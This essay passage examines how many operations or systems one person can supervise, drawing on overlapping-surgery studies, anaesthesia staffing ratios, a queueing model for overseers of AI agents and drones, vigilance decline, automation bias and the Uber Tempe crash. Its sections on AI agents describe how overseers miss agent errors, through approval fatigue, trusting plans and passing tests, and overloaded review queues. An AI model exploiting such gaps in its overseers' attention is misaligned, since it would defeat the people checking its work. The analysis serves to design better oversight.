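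In *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023) objected that the study included emergencies and did not adjust for patients' existing illnesses. They expect surgeons who are worried about a patient not to schedule much overlap, which is good practice but makes overlap look safer than it is. They took the finding that overlap reduced complications as a sign that the analysis had left out something important.

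Selection could also exaggerate harm. Overlap was rare in Ontario, and a broken hip can't wait long, so a surgeon there may have run two rooms mainly on days when the hospital was overstretched. Matching by surgeon and hospital doesn't remove the effect of such days. Dy and colleagues also fault the Ontario study for not adjusting for patients' other illnesses, although Ravi and colleagues did account for overall health when they analysed the length of overlap.

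Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise but does not remove a bias they share. *Does overlapping surgery result in worse surgical outcomes?* (2019) combined 14 sets of analyses and found no significant difference in deaths or complications. *Overlapping surgery in arthroplasty* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion from nine studies of hip and knee replacement with 120,625 patients. *Do overlapping neurosurgical procedures affect patient outcomes?* (2023) found fewer deaths with overlap across eight studies, but it gives three reasons for caution: selection bias, data mostly from busy academic centres, and differing definitions of "critical portion".

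Patient Safety Solutions also suspects publication bias, because most of the studies come from hospitals where double-booking is well established. The neurosurgical review tested for it and found none, but a test based on only eight studies can easily miss it.

### Overlap and absence

Even a perfect comparison of overlapping and non-overlapping operations wouldn't show whether a surgeon's presence matters, because the two groups may hardly differ in how often the surgeon misses a critical portion. A surgeon who follows Medicare's rule attends every critical portion of both overlapping operations, while a surgeon with only one patient may still leave early or step out for a long phone call. Lynde and colleagues make this point about Pitts's data, which did not show how much of any operation the surgeon attended, even when there was no second patient.

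Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's risk of complications doubles from 10% to 20% when the surgeon misses a critical portion of the operation, and that surgeons miss one in 2% of single operations and 5% of overlapping ones. Complications would occur in 10.2% of single operations and 10.5% of overlapping ones. A study would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, so most studies would report no significant difference even though absence doubled the risk. About 200 patients in each group would be enough if researchers could instead compare patients whose surgeon was present for the critical portions with otherwise similar patients whose surgeon was not.

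We would also expect a null result if presence matters a great deal and surgeons who double-book take care to be there for the critical portions. In that case, the result would suggest that the presence rule was working. The records can't distinguish this from presence making no difference because, as Dy and colleagues acknowledge, their hospitals did not record when the critical portions took place.

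*Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It followed British hip fracture patients at 77 hospitals for four months after surgery. Residents did most or all of the operation in 11,365 cases. A consultant was in the operating theatre for 8,309 of these and absent for 3,056. After adjustment, the death rates were almost identical. The share of patients who needed another operation was 1.7% without a consultant in the room and 3.3% with one.

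Patients did worse with a consultant in the room, probably because consultants stayed for sicker patients, harder operations and less experienced residents. About 16% of the supervised patients were in the two worst categories of general health before surgery, compared with 11% of the unsupervised. Unsupervised patients also had less than half the rate of acute kidney injury and little more than half the rate of heart attacks, and it is hard to see how a consultant's presence could cause kidney injury. Goh and colleagues give a similar explanation, and warn that their findings don't prove that every resident can work without supervision.

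Their study suggests that hospitals can identify some residents and patients who don't need a consultant in the room. It can't show what would have happened to the other patients if their consultants had left. It also counts consultants as present whether or not they were scrubbed and ready to operate, and doesn't separate the critical portion of the operation from the rest.

### How to measure the effect of absence

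It would be unethical to randomly assign surgeons to leave during critical portions of an operation. However, a hospital could take patients whom the surgeon considers suitable for either arrangement and randomly assign half to overlapping operations and half to go under anaesthesia only when the surgeon has no other patient. This would prevent surgeons from choosing healthier patients for overlap, but it would still measure the effect of overlap rather than of the surgeon's absence. Patient Safety Solutions doubts that anyone will ever run a randomised trial.

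To measure a surgeon's absence, researchers would need to log when the surgeon enters and leaves the room, and when each critical portion begins and ends. They would need to list the critical steps before the operation, so that nobody could change afterwards which steps counted. They could then count supervision lapses, times when a critical portion is under way and no qualified surgeon is free to attend to it.

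Delays could provide something close to random assignment. In the earlier hip replacement example, the surgeon was still busy with patient A when patient B's critical portion was due to start. The length of A's operation has little to do with B's health, so researchers could compare second patients whose surgeon was running late with those whose surgeon was on time. They would have to separate the effect of the surgeon's absence from other effects of the delay, because B may also spend longer under anaesthesia and the surgeon may arrive tired.

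Hospitals could also start using a stricter presence rule on randomly assigned dates, with hospitals still waiting to start as the comparison group. This would measure the rule's effect in practice, including the effect of any evasion. It is probably the most direct test of whether a presence requirement is substantive.

Follow-up should last at least a year for operations such as hip replacement, where complications can appear late. The editorial published with Ravi and colleagues' study called for large prospective studies at many hospitals, with long follow-up. Patient Safety Solutions would rather investigate the causes of every bad outcome, because serious harm from overlap is rare and barely changes the averages in a large sample. Such investigations are slow and expensive, and can't measure how much overlap raises the overall risk, but they can reveal cases in which a resident called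 for help and nobody came.

### Harm that an average can hide

Suppose a hospital double-books 10,000 operations a year, 1,000 of them on high-risk patients. Suppose also that overlap causes the entire 1.1-percentage-point difference in death rates that Sun and colleagues found among such patients, and has no effect on the other 9,000. Overlap would then cause 11 extra deaths a year. Averaged over all 10,000 operations, the increase would be 0.11 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from zero even in Sun's study. The hospital could prevent all 11 deaths by no longer double-booking high-risk patients, and could still double-book the other 9,000 operations.

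The confidence interval for high-risk patients ran from 1 to 22 extra deaths per 1,000, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The estimate is still a better guide to who needs the surgeon present than the overall average, which mostly describes patients who were going to be fine. Jena similarly told the Harvard Gazette that hospitals need to consider whether each patient is a good candidate for overlapping surgery.

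How much risk is acceptable also depends on what patients gain. Kim and colleagues suggest that overlap could help hospitals with long waiting lists, but Pandit and colleagues argue that it doesn't increase the number of operations. In their example, two rooms are open for eight hours, each operation takes 90 minutes and each room needs 30 minutes between patients. Two surgeons working separately complete eight operations. One surgeon moving between the rooms also completes eight, but one room finishes half an hour late. For three studies of real schedules, Pandit and colleagues calculate that overlap led to 17% to 43% fewer operations than two separate lists would have allowed.

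That comparison assumes that the hospital has a second senior surgeon. If it doesn't, one room may stand empty unless operations overlap, and patients can come to harm while they wait. Pandit and colleagues accept that overlap may be worthwhile as a temporary measure when surgeons are scarce. Even then, the hospital could give the overlapping slots to lower-risk patients.

The same reasoning applies to other work in which most cases are routine and a few are dangerous, such as supervising robotaxis and AI agents. Removing the overseer might barely change the average accident rate and still be disastrous in the few cases where a person would have prevented an accident. Concentrating supervision on those cases works only if someone can identify them beforehand. Surgeons can estimate a patient's risk before the first incision, but an AI agent's task may look routine at the start and become dangerous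 later.

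## How many operations can one person supervise?

A surgeon who double-books usually has two patients. US anaesthesiologists often cover three or four at once, moving between rooms while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. Hospital software logs the stages of an anaesthetic to the minute, so anaesthesia offers better evidence on supervision ratios than surgery does. That evidence suggests that the number of operations one person can cover depends less on the total work than on how often two operations need that person at the same moment.

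### Medicare's limit of four

Medicare's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets anaesthesiologists direct up to four anaesthetics at once. Besides the duties described earlier, they must ensure that qualified people carry out any procedures they don't perform themselves, provide care after the anaesthetic, and take on no other work that would interfere with these duties. They must also personally document that they met the conditions. A policy at Children's Hospital Los Angeles lets an anaesthesiologist who is directing four cases deal with a short emergency in the immediate area.

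Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that handles Medicare claims, calls this arrangement "medical direction" and distinguishes it from "medical supervision", in which the physician is less involved.

Medicare's fees have rewarded doctors for covering more rooms. From 1998, the Medicare Carriers Manual, an older guide to the payment rules, set the fee for each case an anaesthesiologist directed at half of what they would receive for doing it alone. Directing four equal cases therefore paid twice as much as doing one alone.

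The limit of four doesn't control when the operations start. The anaesthesiologist has to take part in induction, when the patient loses consciousness, and in emergence, when the patient wakes up. If four patients are ready for induction at 7:30, an anaesthesiologist without help can comply only by making three of them wait.

### A year of records from 24 operating rooms

Epstein and Dexter's *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (2012) calculated how often such conflicts would arise. It used 15,656 weekday records from 24 operating rooms at a large Philadelphia hospital over the year starting in May 2010.

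They began by listing the times when an anaesthesiologist would have to be with the patient, either for a planned task or because the patient showed signs of trouble. The table gives the main ones.

| Event | What counted as critical |
|---|---|
| Induction of general anaesthesia | From the patient's arrival in the room until 3 minutes after the breathing tube is in |
| Emergence | The 3 minutes after the tube comes out |
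| Turning the patient face down or face up | A few minutes before and after |
| Low oxygen | Saturation below 90% for 2 minutes, until it recovers |
| Low blood pressure | Median systolic pressure below 70 over 10 minutes, until it recovers |
| Fast heartbeat | Median above 110 beats a minute over 5 minutes, until it slows |

They then counted how many rooms had a critical portion under way in each minute of the day. The highest count that lasted at least five minutes was the number of anaesthesiologists the hospital needed that day. At a ratio of 1:2, the hospital would have 12 anaesthesiologists for its 24 rooms, so supervision would lapse if 13 rooms needed one at the same time. At 1:3 it would have eight, so supervision would lapse at nine rooms.

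At 1:2, at least one lapse would have occurred on 35% of days. At 1:3, the figure was 99%.

Most lapses occurred at the start of the day. The number of simultaneous critical portions peaked by 8:00 am on at least 96% of days, because many rooms started their first patients at the same time. Those patients took an average of 22 minutes from entering the room to being ready for the surgical team. When Epstein and Dexter excluded the period up to 8:00 am and ignored staff breaks, the share of days with a lapse fell from 99% to 14% at a 1:3 ratio, and to zero at 1:2.

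A hospital could try to achieve this by staggering its first operations, which would spread out the anaesthesiologists' work without reducing it. It could also bring in extra anaesthesiologists for the first hour and then release them for research or administration. The 14% is probably optimistic as a forecast for staggering, because the calculation removes the early inductions altogether, whereas a hospital would have to fit them in later, when they might clash with something else.

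Breaks are the other complication, because somebody has to relieve the person at the patient's side for lunch. When Epstein and Dexter included breaks after 8:00, the 1:3 figure rose from 14% of days to 62%, while the 1:2 figure rose only to 2%. A hospital that moves to 1:3 to save money may therefore have to spend some of the savings on relief staff.

These results closely match a 2007 simulation by Paoletti and Marty, which used data from several French hospitals to model suites of 2 to 18 operating rooms. Epstein and Dexter report that the simulated risk of at least one lapse in a day at a 1:2 ratio ranged from 14% to 87%. The risk was higher when operations were short, because each new patient adds an induction and an emergence, and lower in large suites, where more colleagues can step in.

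Paoletti and Marty also tried adding a "floater", an anaesthetist with no assigned rooms who goes wherever help is needed, and the risk fell sharply. Epstein and Dexter extrapolated from these results to 24 rooms at 1:2 and estimated that one floater would cut lapses to 12% of days. In their own records, reaching the same figure took about 14 anaesthesiologists instead of 12. In both cases, adding one or two people to about a dozen prevented most of the lapses.

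Both studies assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could help in any room. That assumption is optimistic, because a colleague may not know the patient or feel qualified to perform a particular nerve block.

### Delay and danger

The study annoyed many anaesthesiologists. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead objected to the word "lapses". They said Epstein and Dexter had found only overlaps between periods the study defined as critical, and had not studied what anaesthesiologists actually did. In practice, a case sometimes waits until the anaesthesiologist is free.

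Officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists made a related point in a letter published with Abouleish and Stead's. They complained that the study used the same term for starting an induction a few minutes late, which inconveniences the surgeon at most, and for having nobody free when a patient's oxygen drops, which may endanger the patient. They also said its definitions of the critical portions were far too broad.

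In Epstein and Dexter's data, signs of physical trouble accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes. Most of the rest were planned tasks, many of which could have started later. So the 35% is best read as the share of days on which someone would have had to wait for a supervisor or go without one. It is unknown how many of those days would have involved danger.

Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues raised a different objection. They thought an anaesthesiologist need not be in the room for induction or emergence if the case was straightforward and the nurse anaesthetist was experienced, as long as the anaesthesiologist was immediately available. If they are right, the presence rule serves little purpose for many patients, and a hospital could cover more rooms without doing much harm.

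The Society's officers dismissed this as hearsay that did not reflect the American standard of care, and insisted that the anaesthesiologist must take part in person. That position is hard to reconcile with their other complaint, because if every induction needs the anaesthesiologist, two simultaneous inductions do conflict, and a narrower definition can only shorten the conflict. Epstein and Dexter replied that if anaesthesiologists decide every day which case to start first, as the officers had written, then waiting must be common, as the study had found.

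Epstein and Dexter measured timing rather than injuries, so their data can't settle whether the colleagues were right.

### Patients' outcomes at higher ratios

Ten years later, Burns and colleagues examined outcomes in a much larger study, *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022). It covered 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering during that patient's surgery. They then matched patients across four levels of coverage so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital.

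The table shows how many patients died within 30 days or had a serious complication, such as heart or breathing trouble, bleeding or infection.

| Average operations covered | Patients | Deaths and serious complications |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation. Compared with patients whose anaesthesiologist covered one to two operations, the odds of a bad outcome were 4% higher at two to three operations and 15% higher at three to four. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, although the first is small. If the higher ratio caused all of the 15% difference, it would harm about one extra patient in every 145, or about 460 of the 67,010 patients in the three-to-four group.

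Whether it caused them is less certain, because selection could bias the comparison in either direction, as in the studies of overlapping surgery. Sachin Kheterpal of the University of Michigan, where the team worked, said in the university's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that anaesthesiologists had long thought they should cover four rooms only in situations they considered safe. If they acted on that view, the study would understate the harm, but it would overstate the harm if the high ratios occurred mainly on the hospitals' busiest days.

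An average ratio is also weak evidence of how often the critical portions of operations overlapped, since an anaesthesiologist who averaged 3.5 operations with staggered starts may have attended every critical portion. Because the measure combines deaths and complications, the result doesn't show that more patients died.

Every patient in the study had another anaesthesia clinician in the room throughout, usually a nurse anaesthetist. The results are therefore about the value of a second, more senior person. An AI agent often has no one else watching it, so having its overseer supervise many operations at once could do more harm.

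### Calculating how often demands coincide

A simple model shows how the chance of several systems needing a supervisor at once grows with the number of systems. Suppose one person oversees *n* AI systems, and each needs the person a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others.

At any moment, the chance that no system needs help is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one does is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more need help at once:

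1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

If each system needs the person 5% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Systems | Average demand on the person's time | Chance that two or more need help at once | Chance that a system needing help has to compete for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 8.6% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 26% | 62% |
| 40 | 200% | 60% | 86% |

When one of ten systems needs help, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine needs it too, as the final column shows. In deciding whether the overseer can take on more systems, this overlap matters more than the 60% of the time when none of the ten needs anything.

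Robotics researchers often start from the total work instead. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality interface for drone fleets, describes fan-out, an estimate of the largest number of drones one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can usefully keep going (activity time) divided by the time the person spends on it (interaction time). If each drone works for ten minutes on 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 20.

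Thirty seconds in ten minutes is 5%, so this case is the third row of the table. An operator with 20 such drones would have to work without a pause, and if the drones needed attention at random times, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, which an operator could reach only if no two drones needed attention at the same time.

When two systems need the same supervisor at once, the harm depends on whether one of them can wait. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that when people supervise several systems remotely, the time they have to intervene is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. A drone that can hover safely gives its operator more of that time, just as a patient who is still awake can wait for anaesthesia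 to begin.

### When one cause hits many systems

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model, and it failed badly in the Philadelphia operating rooms. If each of the 24 rooms had needed an anaesthesiologist 15% of the time (a guess), independently of the others, 13 or more would have needed one at once in about one minute out of 100,000. In the records, this happened for at least five minutes on 35% of days, because the rooms shared a starting time.

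AI systems that share a model, a website or a location can fail at the same time. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake after an update, and agents that depend on the same website will all get stuck if it goes down. Robotaxis in one city face the same power cuts and storms, so a whole fleet can stop at once.

Suppose ten agents each need help 5% of the time, but always at the same moment and for the same reason. On average they need half of one person's time, the same as if they needed help independently. The chance that two or more need help at once is 5%, compared with 8.6% for independent agents. But whenever it happens, all ten need help and nine have to wait. With independent agents, the chance that even four need help at once is about 0.1%. A company that measured only how busy its overseers were on a normal day couldn't tell which kind of agents it had.

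Spare capacity works well when agents need help at the same time by chance. With four overseers and 40 independent agents, each agent again needing help 5% of the time, the risk depends on whether overseers can help each other. If each overseer helps only their own ten agents, at least one overseer faces two or more demands at once about 30% of the time. If any overseer can help any agent, there are too few overseers only when five or more agents need help, which happens 4.8% of the time. A fifth overseer with no assigned agents, like the floater, would reduce that to 1.4%. These figures exclude the time an overseer needs to understand what an unfamiliar agent has been doing.

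The fifth overseer is almost useless when one fault affects all 40 agents at once, because 35 of them still have to wait for help. The company needs agents that can pause without doing harm, or a single action that fixes all of them, such as undoing the faulty update.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, which varies with the risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. These measures resemble staggered starts and floaters. They improve on a fixed ratio because they respond to the number of requests waiting, so the limit tightens when many things go wrong at once. Pausing an agent is also usually easier than postponing an operation.

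### Drones and swarms

Under current US rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver to pilot several aircraft at once, to be in command of them or to serve as their visual observer, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on managing teams of AI agents.

That may soon change for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a proposed rule for them in August 2025. Under the proposal, the FAA would evaluate, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The final rule was still under government review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Case-by-case approval makes sense if the safe number of drones depends on how often they need help and whether they can wait for it, but it relies heavily on the quality of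 the applicant's evidence.

Military researchers have tested ratios far above 1:1. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In a US military exercise in November 2021, a commander wearing a virtual reality headset directed a swarm of about 100 ground and flying robots through missions in a mock town. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body sensors, and 3.2% of its 12,181 usable estimates showed overload.

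Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that the overloads were frequent but lasted only a few minutes. According to ZME Science, they often arose because the commander had to devise new tactics or reassign robots, not just because of the number of robots. This fits the idea that peaks in workload matter more than the average. A few minutes of overload may be harmless if the robots can carry on without instructions, but disastrous if one is about to hit somebody.

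The commander supervised the 100 robots less closely than an anaesthesiologist supervises four patients. The commander gave orders to groups, such as to survey the outside of a building, and software chose suitable robots nearby. Robots with low batteries arranged their own replacements, and the mission could succeed even if some robots were lost. The result also comes from only two commanders, both trained on the system, and from the team that built it. It shows that one person can direct a large swarm, but doesn't establish that one person can catch each robot's dangerous errors.

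### AI agents

Most people who use programming agents still run one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examined a week's use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Inside the company, only 10.7% kept to a single agent, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point in the week. If OpenAI's staff are early adopters, as seems likely, many other people will soon be supervising several agents at once.

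For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers about running several agents at once. Most ran two to four, and three was the most common number. All found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. They sometimes discovered that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer to a question. One developer had forgotten what they told an agent to do by the time it needed attention again.

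The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log for each agent and shows on one screen which agents need attention. When 16 developers tried it, the number of agents they ran at their busiest rose from an average of 2.31 to 3.25, and they finished tasks 63% faster. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks lasted 20 minutes and did not require anyone to review the code, so the study can't show whether the developers missed more errors as they took on more agents.

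A better display shows the overseer which agents are waiting, but someone still has to decide which to help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day, while the other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers may combine two discounts. In the paper's mathematical model, the person is available only now and then and can answer one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can work on other parts of its task or search for an answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds one.

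They prove that no method that scores each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer first, because the right choice depends on all the questions waiting. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. Their method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below those of three common rules for when to ask.

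This could greatly reduce the losses from waiting, but it applies to agents that can identify what information they lack. An agent that is about to delete the wrong files and detects no problem never joins the queue. The overseer has to find that error by checking, and a long queue leaves less time for checking. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect. As work piles up, each minute spent on one output delays everything behind it, so a sensible reviewer checks only the outputs that look riskiest and lets more of the others through. Adding agents can therefore reduce the overseer's chances of both noticing an error and responding in time.

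## Why do people watching a machine miss its failures?

An overseer with only one machine to watch, and no queue of requests, can still miss its failures. People become less likely to notice rare signals the longer they watch. They also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They lose track of what the machine is doing, and they get out of practice at the work it has taken over. All four problems affect even trained people who want to do the job well.

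### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched their screens, the more blips they missed, even though they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious reason to care. In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory with a "clock test". A pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and about 12 times in 20 minutes it jumped twice the usual distance. Volunteers watched for up to two hours and had to report each double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*. In many later experiments, at least half of the drop in accuracy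 came within 15 minutes and all of it within 35. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A rule that only tells overseers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

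Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Watchers might become worse at telling a signal from the background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop paying attention for a while. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe one study that found all three changes, but later studies using the same method found good evidence only for the extra caution and the lapses. If the later studies are right, a sharper display would recover only part of the loss, because the loss comes mainly from caution and lapses in attention.

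People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. This probably makes an AI agent's activity log hard to watch, because it may add hundreds of routine lines in a few minutes.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports little or no decline over several hours in some experiments where people monitored 6 to 36 sources. But the people in those experiments missed many signals from the start.

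### Automation bias

A person can be alert, look at the right thing and still accept a machine's mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the grades wrong.

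| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the system's suggestion was right. It helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group graded more than half of those cases incorrectly.

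The order of work contributes to missed failures. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. An employer could make overseers record their own judgement first, but this would use up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts that experienced programmers take when they oversee AI agents. The programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These shortcuts usually work, which is why people adopt them, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Answering many approval prompts can also cause approval fatigue, which leads people to check the agent's work even less carefully.

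### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

Suppose a warning sign appears 90% of the time when a machine is failing and 1% of the time when it is working properly (these figures are invented). If the machine is failing in one moment out of ten, a person who sees the sign can be 91% sure that something is wrong. If it is failing in one moment out of 10,000, the chance that something is wrong when the sign appears is less than 1%.

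The watcher of the more reliable machine therefore has a good reason to ignore the sign, since it will be a false alarm more than 99 times out of 100. Reacting to about 111 false alarms for each real failure might still be worthwhile if a failure could kill someone, but few people would keep reacting promptly after the first 50.

Reliable machines also give their overseers little practice at spotting failures. An overseer who works 2,000 hours a year has 200 failures a year to catch if the machine fails every 10 hours, but only one every five years if it fails every 10,000 hours. In experiments, people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who trained with rare ones, whether or not signals were frequent in that test.

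A better machine can still be safer overall, even if its overseer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its overseer catches 80, so 20 get through. An improved version makes 10, and the overseer, now bored and out of practice, catches four, so only six get through. But the overseer now prevents four accidents a year instead of 80, and a few mistaken interventions could cancel out that benefit. A presence requirement can therefore become a formality even if nobody relaxes it.

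### The seconds needed to take over

Drivers continually update a mental picture of the road while they steer, but they can let it go out of date when they watch a car steer itself. Psychologists call this picture situation awareness, which includes perceiving the relevant facts and understanding what they mean.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars. On average, people took about 2.7 seconds to respond, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 54 metres. The averages in individual studies ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds.

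*Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that people in a driving simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control. A driver could therefore take over within a three-second limit and still steer unsteadily for the next half minute.

Any definition of "immediately available" should include this recovery time. A surgeon who arrives from another room in one minute may need several more to learn what the resident has done. Programmers overseeing AI agents face a similar delay, because they can become so detached from the code that even simple faults are hard to find and fix. Unlike a driver at 45 mph, though, they can usually pause the agent while they catch up.

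### Losing the skill to intervene

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are least prepared to do. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest, including breakdowns, to the operator. Handling a breakdown takes more skill than routine operation, but the operator no longer gets the routine practice that builds and maintains that skill. Bainbridge also warned that the first overseers of an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand, which their successors won't have done.

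One of the first direct tests in medicine came from four Polish clinics that began using AI during colonoscopies to find polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. After introducing the AI, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did both sets.

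Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The odds of finding one were 31% lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

That would be a fast decline for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, and other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, counting those done with and without AI, had nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou does mention a plausible mechanism for the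 decline. In another experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps for them.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

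| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish one.

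The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may have missed mainly small growths. So far there is only weak evidence that a few months of AI assistance reduces an expert's skill. Neither study tested Bainbridge's more worrying case, in which a person stops doing the work for years or never learns it.

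### The death in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 is the best-documented case of an overseer who was present and paid to watch but wasn't watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A modified Volvo had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when, just before 10 pm, a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, at a spot with street lights but no crosswalk.

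| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking |
| 1 | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the system began a plan to slow gradually |
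| 0.02 | The driver began to steer away |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid hard stops for false alarms and to let the driver take over.

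Uber was therefore relying on the driver in the emergencies its software couldn't handle. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, which the NTSB considers probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

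The driver was experienced and, as far as the NTSB could tell, not tired. Uber had trained the driver for at least three weeks and given them a bonus for good performance, and the driver had completed the same test loop 73 times with the car driving itself. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driver took control three seconds after the system warned that it was disengaging. The driver could respond to a clear alarm within seconds, but the alarm before the crash came only a fifth of a second before impact.

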